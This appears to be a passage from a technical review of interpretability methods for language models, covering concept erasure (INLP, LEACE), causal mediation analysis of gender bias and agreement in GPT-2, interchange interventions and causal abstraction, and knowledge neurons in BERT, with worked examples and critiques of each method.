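3. Train another classifier on the new vectors, since other directions may still predict the property, and remove its direction too.
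4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always choosing the most common label.

With more than two labels, each round can remove several directions. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy.

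Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words. In their first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its normal accuracy was about 94%. They removed each property from the final layer and added two controls. The random control removes the same number of randomly chosen directions, to measure how much damage comes simply from making the vector poorer. The selectivity control gives the true labels back to the model after the removal and retrains its last step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the labels is enough to explain the damage. (This differs from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.)

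| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Types of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
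| Phrase starts | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always choosing the more common label. Yet removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt word prediction.

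Dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object, show why the random control matters. Removing information about these labels lowered accuracy by 87 points, while removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so the random removal left just 30. The five-point difference supports the conclusion that the chosen directions mattered more than random ones. It does not measure how much BERT relies on dependency labels, because removing nearly every direction at random also destroys most of the information about them. Nor does the small difference show that the labels are unimportant, since accuracy had little further to fall.

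The evidence is much stronger for fine parts of speech, where the gap between the two removals was 44 points, and for coarse ones, where it was 28. But the control matches only the number of directions, and those chosen by a classifier may account for more of the variation between words than random ones do. In the selectivity control, returning the labels restored accuracy for coarse parts of speech but only partly for dependency labels, so INLP must have removed other useful information along with the dependency labels. Some scores exceed the original 94% because the extra labels and retraining help even an intact model.

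The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the final layer when BERT can see the word. With the word hidden, removing information about phrase starts or ends lowered accuracy by about one point, and the loss was larger when Elazar and colleagues removed it from some middle layers. The effect of removal on hidden words also varied widely by kind of word. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In one case, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". The hidden-word test was uninformative for dependency labels because INLP and the random control both erased the entire vector and left accuracy at 4.7%.

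### When the probe finds the wrong direction

INLP relies on a classifier trained to predict a property to find the directions that represent it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can fail even when the property has its own separate features that predict it perfectly. If other features also separate the hardest training examples, a classifier can achieve a wider margin between the two classes by using both sets of features.

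Suppose a vector has one coordinate for profession and one for gender, and a model uses only the first. Two people with the same profession have the vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3). If the gender probe learns the slanted direction w = (0.5, 1), one round of INLP changes these vectors to (−0.4, 0.2) and (2, −1). The profession coordinates now have opposite signs, so the model may give these people different answers, even though gender did not affect its answers before. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from a drop in accuracy that the model used gender.

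The selectivity control might not catch this error. In the example, the new profession coordinate is 0.8 × profession − 0.4 × gender, so a retrained layer given the person's gender can recover the profession exactly. The random control would not catch it either, because random directions do not share the probe's bias towards features correlated with gender.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem on four datasets. As the property became more strongly correlated with the main task, INLP removed more of the information needed for that task, until the model performed no better than chance. Further rounds also shrink the vectors and can reduce them to zero. The method in *Shielded Representations* (2023) is designed to avoid this by following the gradients of a nonlinear probe. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on group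 averages hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changes the rest of the space less.

### Erasing a concept in one step

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why group averages are enough. They proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss, exactly when every group has the same mean vector. A linear score averaged over a group equals the score of the group's mean, so groups with equal means have equal average scores. Their method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, achieves this with the smallest possible average squared change to the vectors:

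r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

μ is the overall mean. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction (whitening), P picks out the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts only the part of each vector that lies in those directions. With *k* labels, it removes at most *k* − 1 directions, or at most 40 for BERT's 41 dependency labels. Removing the same number of random directions would leave most of the vector intact, making the comparison much fairer.

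LEACE removes only linear information. For example, if a feature is −1 or +1 equally often in one group and always 0 in another, the group means are equal, but squaring the feature separates the groups perfectly, and later layers of a network can perform such operations. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn, and used it to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech. An exact formula also does not solve the problem of correlated features. If profession and gender are correlated in the data, equalising the average vectors for men and women also removes some information about profession.

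LEACE remains a standard tool. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses it as the main method for removing a concept from a whole dataset and compares it with newer alternatives. One of these, SPLINCE, also makes the concept linearly unpredictable but preserves the covariance between the vectors and the main task's labels. Other methods aim to make the full distribution of vectors independent of the concept, which would also prevent nonlinear classifiers from predicting it. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) groups LEACE and SPLINCE as covariance-based methods and contrasts them with INLP and RLACE, which rely on trained predictors. RLACE trains a linear predictor to recover the concept while training a projection to prevent that recovery.

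Removing information across a whole dataset can still leave it in parts of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that a classifier might fail to predict gender among people in general but succeed among nurses, so in some experiments they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise requires information to be removed within each category of the main task.

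## Causal mediation analysis of gender bias in GPT-2

Removing a property from a model's activations can show that the model uses it, but not which components carry the effect of a particular change in the input to the output. Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of an input into the part that passes through a chosen component, the mediator, and the part that bypasses it. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this method to gender bias in GPT-2, a family of transformer language models that OpenAI released in 2019. They wanted to link a model's internal structure to its predictions, which probes alone cannot do.

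### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

The standard example of mediation comes from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). A drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and may also have an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator.

To measure the direct effect, a researcher gives the drug while preventing it from changing the patient's aspirin intake. For what Pearl calls the controlled direct effect, every patient takes the same dose of aspirin. For the natural direct effect, each patient takes the dose they would have taken without the drug. To measure the natural indirect effect, the researcher withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because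 holding other variables constant cannot block the drug's direct effect.

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, had already defined the natural direct effect. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), they called it the pure direct effect and Pearl renamed it. Robins and Greenland also showed that randomising the treatment is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments in turn. As Pearl explains, the difficulty is that nobody can find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment without treating that patient, who then no longer counts as untreated.

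Neural networks do not have this problem, because a researcher can use activation patching to observe both outcomes for the same prompt and calculate the natural effects directly.

### The three effects

Vig and colleagues measured gender bias by comparing the probabilities of two continuations:

y = p(anti-stereotypical continuation) / p(stereotypical continuation)

For the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio y was 3.1/22.4 ≈ 0.14. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", and y rose to about 13.1.

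Let O be the original prompt and C the changed one. Let y(C, z_O) be the ratio when the model reads C but the mediator z has the activation it had on O. The three effects are:

total effect = E[ y(C, z_C) / y(O, z_O) − 1 ]

natural direct effect = E[ y(C, z_O) / y(O, z_O) − 1 ]

natural indirect effect = E[ y(O, z_C) / y(O, z_O) − 1 ]

E is the average over prompts. For the nurse prompt alone, the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The other two effects each require one more run with a swapped activation:

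| Run | Prompt | Mediator's activation comes from | Ratio of "he" to "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The nurse said that | the nurse prompt | 0.14 |
| Total effect | The man said that | the man prompt | 13.1 |
| Direct effect | The man said that | the nurse prompt | depends on the mediator |
| Indirect effect | The nurse said that | the man prompt | depends on the mediator |

If swapping one neuron's activation in the last row doubled the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, that neuron's indirect effect would be 1. The last two runs are both activation patches, in opposite directions. The indirect effect measures how far the mediator's new activation shifts the model towards "he" while the input stays the same. The direct effect measures how much of the shift remains when the input changes but the mediator keeps its old activation.

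The total effect measures more than bias, because the word "man" is male by definition and even an unbiased model should prefer "he" after it. If a model had a ratio of 1 for the nurse prompt and 13.1 for the man prompt, its total effect would still be 12.1. A component with a large indirect effect may therefore carry ordinary information about grammatical gender as well as a stereotype about nurses.

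### Prompts, models and total effects

To study neurons, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. They replaced professions stereotyped as female with "man" and those stereotyped as male with "woman", and patched activations at the position of that word.

To study attention heads, the researchers adapted two existing collections of sentences about pronouns, Winobias and Winogender. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The changed prompt had "he" instead of "she". The mediator was a head's set of attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to the head's output at the pronoun.

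They tested five sizes of GPT-2, from a distilled version with 82 million parameters to one with about 1.6 billion. The table gives the total effects and the sum of the indirect effects from patching each neuron separately.

| GPT-2 model | Total effect, Winobias | Total effect, professions | Sum of single-neuron indirect effects, professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 0.12 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
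| Small | 0.25 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 0.77 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| Large | 0.75 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| XL | 1.05 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

A small GPT-2 with random weights had a total effect of only 0.12 on the professions dataset, so the large effects come from training. Larger models mostly had larger effects on Winobias, but effects on the professions dataset showed no steady trend with model size.

Vig and colleagues calculated the Winobias figures after discarding sentences with a negative total effect and the quarter of the rest with the weakest effects, which left 87 of 160 for the small model. Without this filter, the small model's total effect was 0.115 instead of 0.249. The main results for heads therefore describe sentences in which changing the pronoun had the expected effect.

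### Ten heads out of 144

In GPT-2 small, a few attention heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. Vig and colleagues built a group of heads by repeatedly adding the one that increased the group's effect most. Patching ten heads was enough to match the effect of patching all 144, and the first six chosen came from layers 4 and 5 of the model's 12.

Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the figure for all 144 is a net result, with some heads partly cancelling others.

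In the nurse and farmer sentence, one of the three heads with the largest effects attended to the stereotypical candidate, another to the words just after it, and the third to the other candidate. Vig had earlier linked the first head to pronouns by looking at its attention patterns, and the intervention showed that this head's attention affected the model's choice.

The effects of patching each head separately added up to nearly the same total as the effect of patching all the heads together. Across the GPT-2 models, the sum differed from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%. Vig and colleagues concluded that the heads work mostly independently and contribute different parts of the effect.

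The neurons' separate effects in the small model, by contrast, added up to only 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another's effects. However, part of the gap may come from measuring effects as ratios. If two neurons each triple the ratio of "he" to "she", each has an effect of 2, but together they multiply the ratio by nine and have an effect of 8. Many tiny effects that add up to 4.0 would compound to e⁴ − 1, or about 54, even if each neuron added a fixed amount to the logit difference. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of interaction inside the network than it first appears.

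About 4% of the neurons were enough to match the joint effect, and 57% of these were in the embedding layer or the first layer after it. The experimental design helps explain this, because the two prompts differ in only one word. Replacing that word's whole embedding is the same as changing the prompt, so it must produce the total effect.

### Why the effects nearly add up

For the attention heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, both for the most important heads individually and for all heads together. In every model except the distilled one, the joint indirect effect was larger than the direct effect, so most of the pronoun's influence passed through the attention weights.

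Direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect in a linear system, but they may not in a nonlinear one, as one of Pearl's examples illustrates. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and recovers only by taking both. If recovery counts as 1 and no recovery as 0, the total effect of the drug is 1. The direct effect is 0, because the patient gets the drug without aspirin, and the indirect effect is also 0, because the patient gets aspirin without the drug. If either medicine alone were enough to cure the patient, both effects would be 1 and would add up to 2.

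Robins and Greenland avoided this discrepancy by measuring the indirect effect while the patient is on the drug. In the first case, adding aspirin then produces recovery, so the indirect effect is 1 and the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect. They always do under this definition, because it assigns the whole interaction to the indirect effect. Vig and colleagues measured both effects from the original prompt, so their definitions did not guarantee this equality. That is why they found it surprising in a highly nonlinear model like a transformer.

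They showed that the effects add up if swapping the mediator's activation changes the ratio by the same amount under either prompt:

y(C, z_C) − y(C, z_O) = y(O, z_C) − y(O, z_O)

Moving y(C, z_O) to the right and subtracting y(O, z_O) from both sides gives:

y(C, z_C) − y(O, z_O) = [y(C, z_O) − y(O, z_O)] + [y(O, z_C) − y(O, z_O)]

Dividing by y(O, z_O) and averaging over prompts turns these three differences into the total, direct and indirect effects. Vig and colleagues compared the two sides of the first equation for every head and every Winobias sentence. A line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and passed through the origin, with an R² of 0.78. The condition therefore held well on average but less well for individual cases.

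The effects on Winobias were small, at about 0.25 in the small model, and a curved function can look almost straight over a short enough distance, so near-additivity does not show that GPT-2 is close to linear in general. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) later showed that indirect effects generally include interactions with other components, and that these interactions become negligible when the model is nearly linear between the two activations. The professions cannot provide a second test, because patching all the neurons there reproduces the changed run exactly and the direct effect is therefore zero by definition.

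### Causal scores for heads and neurons

Vig and colleagues gave every head and neuron a causal score: the proportional change in the model's preference when only that component behaves as it would on a different input. This common measure let researchers rank components, compare layers and test whether a group had more influence than its members did separately. Mueller and colleagues credit this work with popularising causal interpretability and encouraging later attempts to trace behaviours to specific components, the best known of which became causal tracing.

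An effect of 1 always means that the ratio doubled, but Vig and colleagues measured heads and neurons on different prompts, so the scores cannot be used to tell which kind of component matters more for gender bias. The rankings depended less on the formula, since three other measures of the effect produced broadly similar patterns.

Vig and colleagues also found a few influential heads and nearly additive effects in Transformer-XL and XLNet, which, like GPT-2, predict text one token at a time. The results were mixed for BERT and similar models, which have no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words. Depending on the scoring method, the total effect for the large version of BERT ranged from 0.30 to 0.95, and the influence of its heads could look concentrated or spread out.

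### Subject-verb agreement

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues used the same method to study how transformers make a verb agree with its subject. They generated 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures and switched the subject between singular and plural, for example from "author" to "authors". The ratio y was now the probability of the verb form that was wrong for the original subject, divided by the probability of the form that was right for it.

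Changing the subject from singular to plural, or the reverse, makes the previously wrong verb form correct, so the total effect combines the model's preferences on both prompts. If the correct form is 50 times as likely as the wrong one for both subjects, the total effect is 50 × 50 − 1 = 2,499. When the verb directly followed its subject, the effects ranged from 1,000 to 5,000, compared with less than 250 for gender bias. Finlayson and colleagues expected this difference, because training rewards a model for predicting the next word and most text is grammatical.

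Larger models did not consistently have larger total effects. Putting another noun between the subject and verb, as in "The mother behind the cars approves", lowered the effect, but putting an adverb there raised it. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that adverbs signal that a verb is coming. The total effect combines the singular and plural prompts, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 preferred the correct verb form more strongly after plural subjects in every structure.

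To locate the neurons responsible for subject-verb agreement, Finlayson and colleagues selected the 5% in each layer with the largest indirect effects. When the verb directly followed its subject, the effects grew steadily towards the top layer of GPT-2. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at the embedding layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, but XLNet showed only the second. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL use two distinct mechanisms for agreement.

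The position of the patch could explain part of this difference. If they patched neurons at the changed word, as Vig and colleagues did, the patch was at the subject. When the verb comes right after the subject, the model predicts it from the top layer at that position. With a word in between, the model predicts the verb from a later position, which a patch to the top layer at the subject can't affect because no attention layer remains to carry the information forward. The effect would then have to fall to zero at the top layer even if the model used the same mechanism in both cases.

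In layer 21 of the 24-layer GPT-2, structures that linguists would consider similar tended to share more of their most influential neurons. In XLNet, all the structures had similar effects across layers, which suggested a single mechanism, but their most influential neurons overlapped less than in the other models. Similar effects across layers therefore do not show that the same neurons are responsible.

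Attention heads had given the clearest results for gender bias but produced no consistent pattern for agreement. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, a 2022 follow-up, therefore focused on neurons. It found the same two patterns across layers, regardless of language or model design. In models that predict text one token at a time, languages also shared some of the neurons involved in agreement.

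## Interchange interventions and the theory of causal abstraction

A large indirect effect does not show what a component computes. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) asked in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, including its intermediate steps. They also swapped activations between runs, but they used the algorithm to predict the network's answer after each swap.

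### Adding three digits

Suppose a network adds three digits, and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. The researcher writes this algorithm as a causal model with inputs A, B and C and one intermediate variable, S:

S = A + B

output = S + C

The test then has four steps:

1. Choose a place in the network that might hold S, such as a group of units in one layer. This choice is the alignment.
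2. Run the network on a source input, such as 5, 4, 8, and save the activation at that place. In the algorithm, S is now 9.
3. Run the network on a base input, such as 1, 2, 3, but overwrite the activation at that place with the saved one.
4. Make the same change to the algorithm. With S set to 9 and C still 3, it gives 12. Check whether the network also gives 12.

This swap is an interchange intervention. The predicted answer is neither the base's own total (6) nor the source's (17). An ordinary patching experiment usually measures how far the output moves from one prompt's answer towards the other's. Here the algorithm predicts a third number, and other hypotheses about the chosen place predict different ones:

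| What the swapped activation carries | Network's output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| The first digit | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 |
| The second digit | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 |
| The third digit | 1 + 2 + 8 = 11 |
| The sum of the first two | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The total | 17 |

One swap could succeed by luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

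accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output / all swaps tested

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced this measure, along with a method for training networks to pass the test. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

The addition task has 1,000 possible inputs and therefore a million pairs of base and source. A place that carries the sum of the first two digits scores 100%. A place that carries only the first digit scores 10%, because the outputs match only when base and source have the same second digit. A place that the network ignores scores 6.7%, the share of pairs in which the first two digits have the same sum. This baseline rises to 50% if the variable has two equally common values and changing it always changes the answer.

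Even a perfect score doesn't show that the network has already added the first two digits in the chosen units. Those units might hold the two digits separately, with the network adding all three digits only at the end. The swap would then bring over the 5 and the 4, and the output would again be 12. The test does show that the contents of those units affect the output only through their sum. Swapping smaller groups of units could distinguish between the two cases. If a group holds only the first digit, for example, swapping it gives 10.

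### Entailment and the word "not"

The 2020 experiments tested natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Geiger, Richardson and Potts created MoNLI, a dataset of 2,678 sentence pairs that differ by one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. For example, if children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. The word "not", which appears in 1,202 of the pairs, reverses the inference, so "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers".

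A short algorithm solves the whole dataset. It stores the relation between the two differing words in a variable called *lexrel*, reverses that relation if the sentences contain "not", and returns the result.

A BERT model trained on a general inference dataset scored 94.4% on the pairs without "not" and 2.2% on those with it, so it treated both kinds alike. After further training on some of the pairs with "not", it scored 90.0% on pairs whose differing words were not in that training data. It had learned to reverse the relation for new words, but Geiger and colleagues regarded this as weak evidence about its internal steps.

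They looked for *lexrel* at three tokens in each of BERT's 12 layers: the two differing words and the special token BERT uses for classification. Probes predicted the relation accurately at 34 of these 36 places, so they hardly narrowed the search. The researchers then tried random interchange interventions at all 36 and chose the most promising place, the third layer at the differing word of the second sentence. They ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of examples. If this activation plays the role of *lexrel*, BERT should reverse its answer when the source has the opposite relation and keep it when the relation is the same.

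A search through the results found four subsets, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, in which every swap had the predicted effect. Many of these swaps changed BERT's answer, so the agreement did not come from an activation that BERT ignores. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸.

This rules out chance, which is easy to do because similar words probably have similar activations and respond similarly to a swap. The largest subset also contains less than 4% of the examples and about 0.1% of the swaps. It covers only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words, which Geiger and colleagues took as a sign of a coherent area of meaning. They concluded that BERT "at least partially" implements the algorithm. They also noted that the experiment could have missed larger subsets, because BERT may store the relation in different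 places for different inputs, swapping a whole activation vector may be too coarse, and their search was not exhaustive.

The 2020 paper described the method as "not yet formally grounded". The following year, Geiger and three colleagues connected it to the theory of causal abstraction. They tested it on a more complex inference dataset, Multiply Quantified NLI, whose examples come from a tree-structured causal model with many intermediate steps. A BERT-based model with state-of-the-art accuracy realised parts of this structure. A simpler baseline model realised none of it, which shows that a network can fail the test.

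### When one causal model simplifies another

The theory did not begin with neural networks. Rubenstein and colleagues, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), asked when two causal models with different amounts of detail can describe the same system. Their answer, the exact transformation, uses two translations. One, τ, turns a state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one, and the other, ω, does the same for interventions. For a network N and an algorithm H, the requirement is:

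τ( state of N after intervention *i* ) = state of H after intervention ω(*i*)

A researcher can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and apply it to the algorithm. Both procedures must produce the same state for every intervention that ω covers. In the addition example, *i* overwrites the chosen units with the saved activation, ω(*i*) sets S to 9, and τ maps the output to 12.

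Many simple models can satisfy this requirement for the same system, and the 2017 paper gave no criterion for choosing among them. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern compared several stricter definitions and considered one of them, constructive abstraction, the "cleanest". In a constructive abstraction, the variables of the simple model correspond to non-overlapping groups of variables in the detailed one, though some detailed variables may belong to no group. They already saw a use for such simplified models in explainable AI.

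Geiger and colleagues developed the theory further in *Causal Abstraction*, which the Journal of Machine Learning Research published in 2025. They showed that every constructive alignment combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that the simple model does not distinguish. Their example is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, *x* and *y*. It has three hidden units, and its output is half their sum:

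h₁ = max(0, x − y), h₂ = max(0, y − x), h₃ = x + y

For inputs 7 and 4, the units have values 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. To simplify this network, Geiger and colleagues ignore h₃, merge h₁ and h₂ into one variable, and reduce its values to two, "yes" if *x* is at least *y* and "no" otherwise. The resulting algorithm returns *x* for "yes" and *y* for "no".

They present the result as an abstraction of the network, but the last simplification step fails an interchange intervention. When the source input is 2 and 9, h₁ and h₂ are 0 and 7. If these values are swapped into the run on 7 and 4, the network outputs (0 + 7 + 11)/2 = 9, but the algorithm returns 4 when its variable is set to no. The two agree on every ordinary input, but the network also uses the size of the difference between the inputs, which the algorithm discards. The simplified model correctly predicts 9 before the last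 step, when the merged variable still holds both numbers.

In a second example, Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to detect when two pairs of shapes are both matched or both mismatched. The algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 81² = 6,561 swaps for each intermediate variable and 81³ = 531,441 for both together. Geiger and colleagues report that the algorithm abstracts this network exactly. When they trained a network on the same task, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm. They could match the network to the algorithm only after rotating its activations with distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) that learns which directions to swap.

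### Approximate abstraction

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap, and an exact relation fails if even one swap does not match. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this makes it hard to reason about partial explanations. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had proposed a graded version in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which scores a simple model by its largest error over all the interventions considered. Geiger and colleagues generalised the score:

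score = S over *i* drawn from P of Sim( τ(N after *i*), H after ω(*i*) )

Sim measures how similar the two states are, P determines how often each intervention occurs in the test, and S is a summary such as the average or the worst case. Interchange intervention accuracy is the version in which Sim is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and S is the average.

The choice of S can matter a great deal. If a network fails one swap in a thousand, its interchange intervention accuracy is 99.9%, but its worst case is as bad as that of a network that fails every swap. An average is more useful for comparing imperfect explanations, while the worst case matters more if someone intends to rely on an explanation for safety. Geiger and colleagues accept that some uses may require a perfectly faithful explanation for certain inputs.

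### Other methods as special cases

The 2025 paper's main claim is that causal abstraction provides a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover a network's algorithm from its internal workings. To support this, Geiger and colleagues express many existing methods as tests of very small causal models:

| Method | Simple causal model | Intermediate variable |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation analysis | Input → mediator → output | The component's activation |
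| Ablation | Input and a switch → output | Whether the component is intact or ablated |
| Circuit analysis | Input and a switch → output | Whether the connections outside the circuit are intact or cut |
| LIME | Input → output | None |

In mediation analysis, a component's indirect effect equals the total effect when all of the input's influence on the output passes through that component. The simple model then needs no direct arrow from input to output. LIME fits a readable model to a network's outputs near one input. Because it uses only inputs and outputs, it gives the same explanation for two networks that behave alike but work differently inside.

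Path patching, which tests a connection between two components, is a nested interchange intervention. The researcher gives the first component its source activation, holds selected other components at their base values and records what the second component computes. In a new run on the base input, the researcher sets only the second component to its recorded value.

In this common form, an ablation only switches a concept on or off, so it can show that a network uses a concept such as grammatical number, but not how the network represents singular and plural or what it does with them. An interchange intervention on a variable whose values are singular and plural can test both.

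Interchange interventions also help distinguish explaining a network from controlling it. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations. This can work even at a location where the activation is the same for every input. An interchange intervention there has no effect, because it replaces the activation with an identical one. Successful steering therefore does not show that the network normally uses that location to distinguish between inputs.

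However, fitting a method into the framework does not make its findings more informative. In the model for ablation, the output matches the full network's behaviour when the switch is off and a specified degraded behaviour when it is on. This model describes the experiment correctly but does not explain how the intact network produces its answers. The algorithms for addition and entailment explain more because they specify what each intermediate variable means and how the output depends on it.

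The researcher must also choose which algorithm to test and how to align it with the network, because the theory supplies neither. A failed test may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong alignment. Searching over more alignments reduces this risk but creates the opposite one, that a sufficiently flexible alignment will fit an algorithm the network does not use.

The choice of inputs can matter just as much. BERT's interchange intervention accuracy is 100% on the subset of 98 MoNLI examples because Geiger, Richardson and Potts selected examples for which every swap matched. This score does not show how well the algorithm describes BERT on the rest of the dataset. Researchers could get a fairer estimate by choosing the place and the subset using some examples and measuring accuracy on others, as Bau and colleagues did when they ranked units on one set of pictures and tested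 their removal on another.

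## Knowledge neurons in BERT

An interchange intervention tests a proposed algorithm, but no algorithm can work out the capital of Ireland from the words of a prompt. To answer "Dublin", a language model must have stored the fact in its weights during training. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) tried to find the neurons in BERT that express such facts, and reported about four per fact. They searched only the MLP layers because work from the year before had described these layers as a kind of memory.

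### MLP layers as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described an MLP layer (also called a feed-forward layer) as a lookup table. Each neuron *i* has a vector of incoming weights, its key k_i, and a vector of outgoing weights, its value v_i. For an input vector x, and leaving out constant terms:

m_i = f(x · k_i)

output = Σ_i m_i · v_i

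The key determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value is what the neuron adds to the residual stream when active. If a neuron's key matched "The capital of Ireland is" and its value raised the score of "Dublin", that neuron could store the fact by itself.

To see what keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students read the 25 passages that activated each neuron most and found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6. Keys in lower layers mostly matched surface patterns, such as a particular last word, while keys in upper layers more often matched topics, such as television shows. The researchers also converted each value into a ranking of possible next words. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the actual next word in the key's strongest example up to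 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

This evidence is observational, and part of it counts against the idea that a fact is stored in a few neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value. When the layer's top word did match a value's top word, it was usually a common word such as "the" or "of".

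### Scoring the neurons

Dai and colleagues used fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They took 27,738 facts covering 34 relations from ParaRel, an existing collection with about nine wordings per relation. They studied a version of BERT with 12 layers and 3,072 MLP neurons per layer, and measured every neuron's activation at the position of the blank.

Their score is an adaptation of integrated gradients, a method designed to measure how much each part of an input contributes to an output. Let P(w) be the probability of the right answer when a neuron's activation is w, and let w̄ be its normal activation. The score is:

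Attr = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(α·w̄) dα

The score is the normal activation multiplied by the average slope of P between zero and that activation. It uses the average because the slope at a single point can mislead. Suppose the answer's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 as the activation goes from 0 to 2, then stays flat, and the normal activation is 4. The slope at 4 is zero, so the neuron would seem irrelevant if judged by that slope alone. The average slope is 0.075, which gives a score of 4 × 0.075 = 0.3. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 evenly spaced steps.

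The full procedure for one fact was:

1. Write the fact as several prompts with different wordings.
2. Score every neuron on each prompt.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score.
4. Keep only the neurons that pass this threshold for a large enough share of the prompts.

The last step is meant to remove neurons that respond to grammar or particular words, since those neurons should change with the wording. The required share started at 70%, and the researchers adjusted it for each relation until facts averaged between two and five neurons each. The average of 4.13 neurons per fact is therefore partly a result of this setting and cannot by itself show that BERT stores facts in so few places. Most of the neurons were in the top layers.

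All of this is attribution, which ranks neurons by their estimated influence. Dai and colleagues intervened afterwards, by setting the chosen neurons to zero or doubling their activations. The attribution score, as written, is itself the result of a zero ablation, because its integral simplifies to P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost when that one neuron is set to zero.

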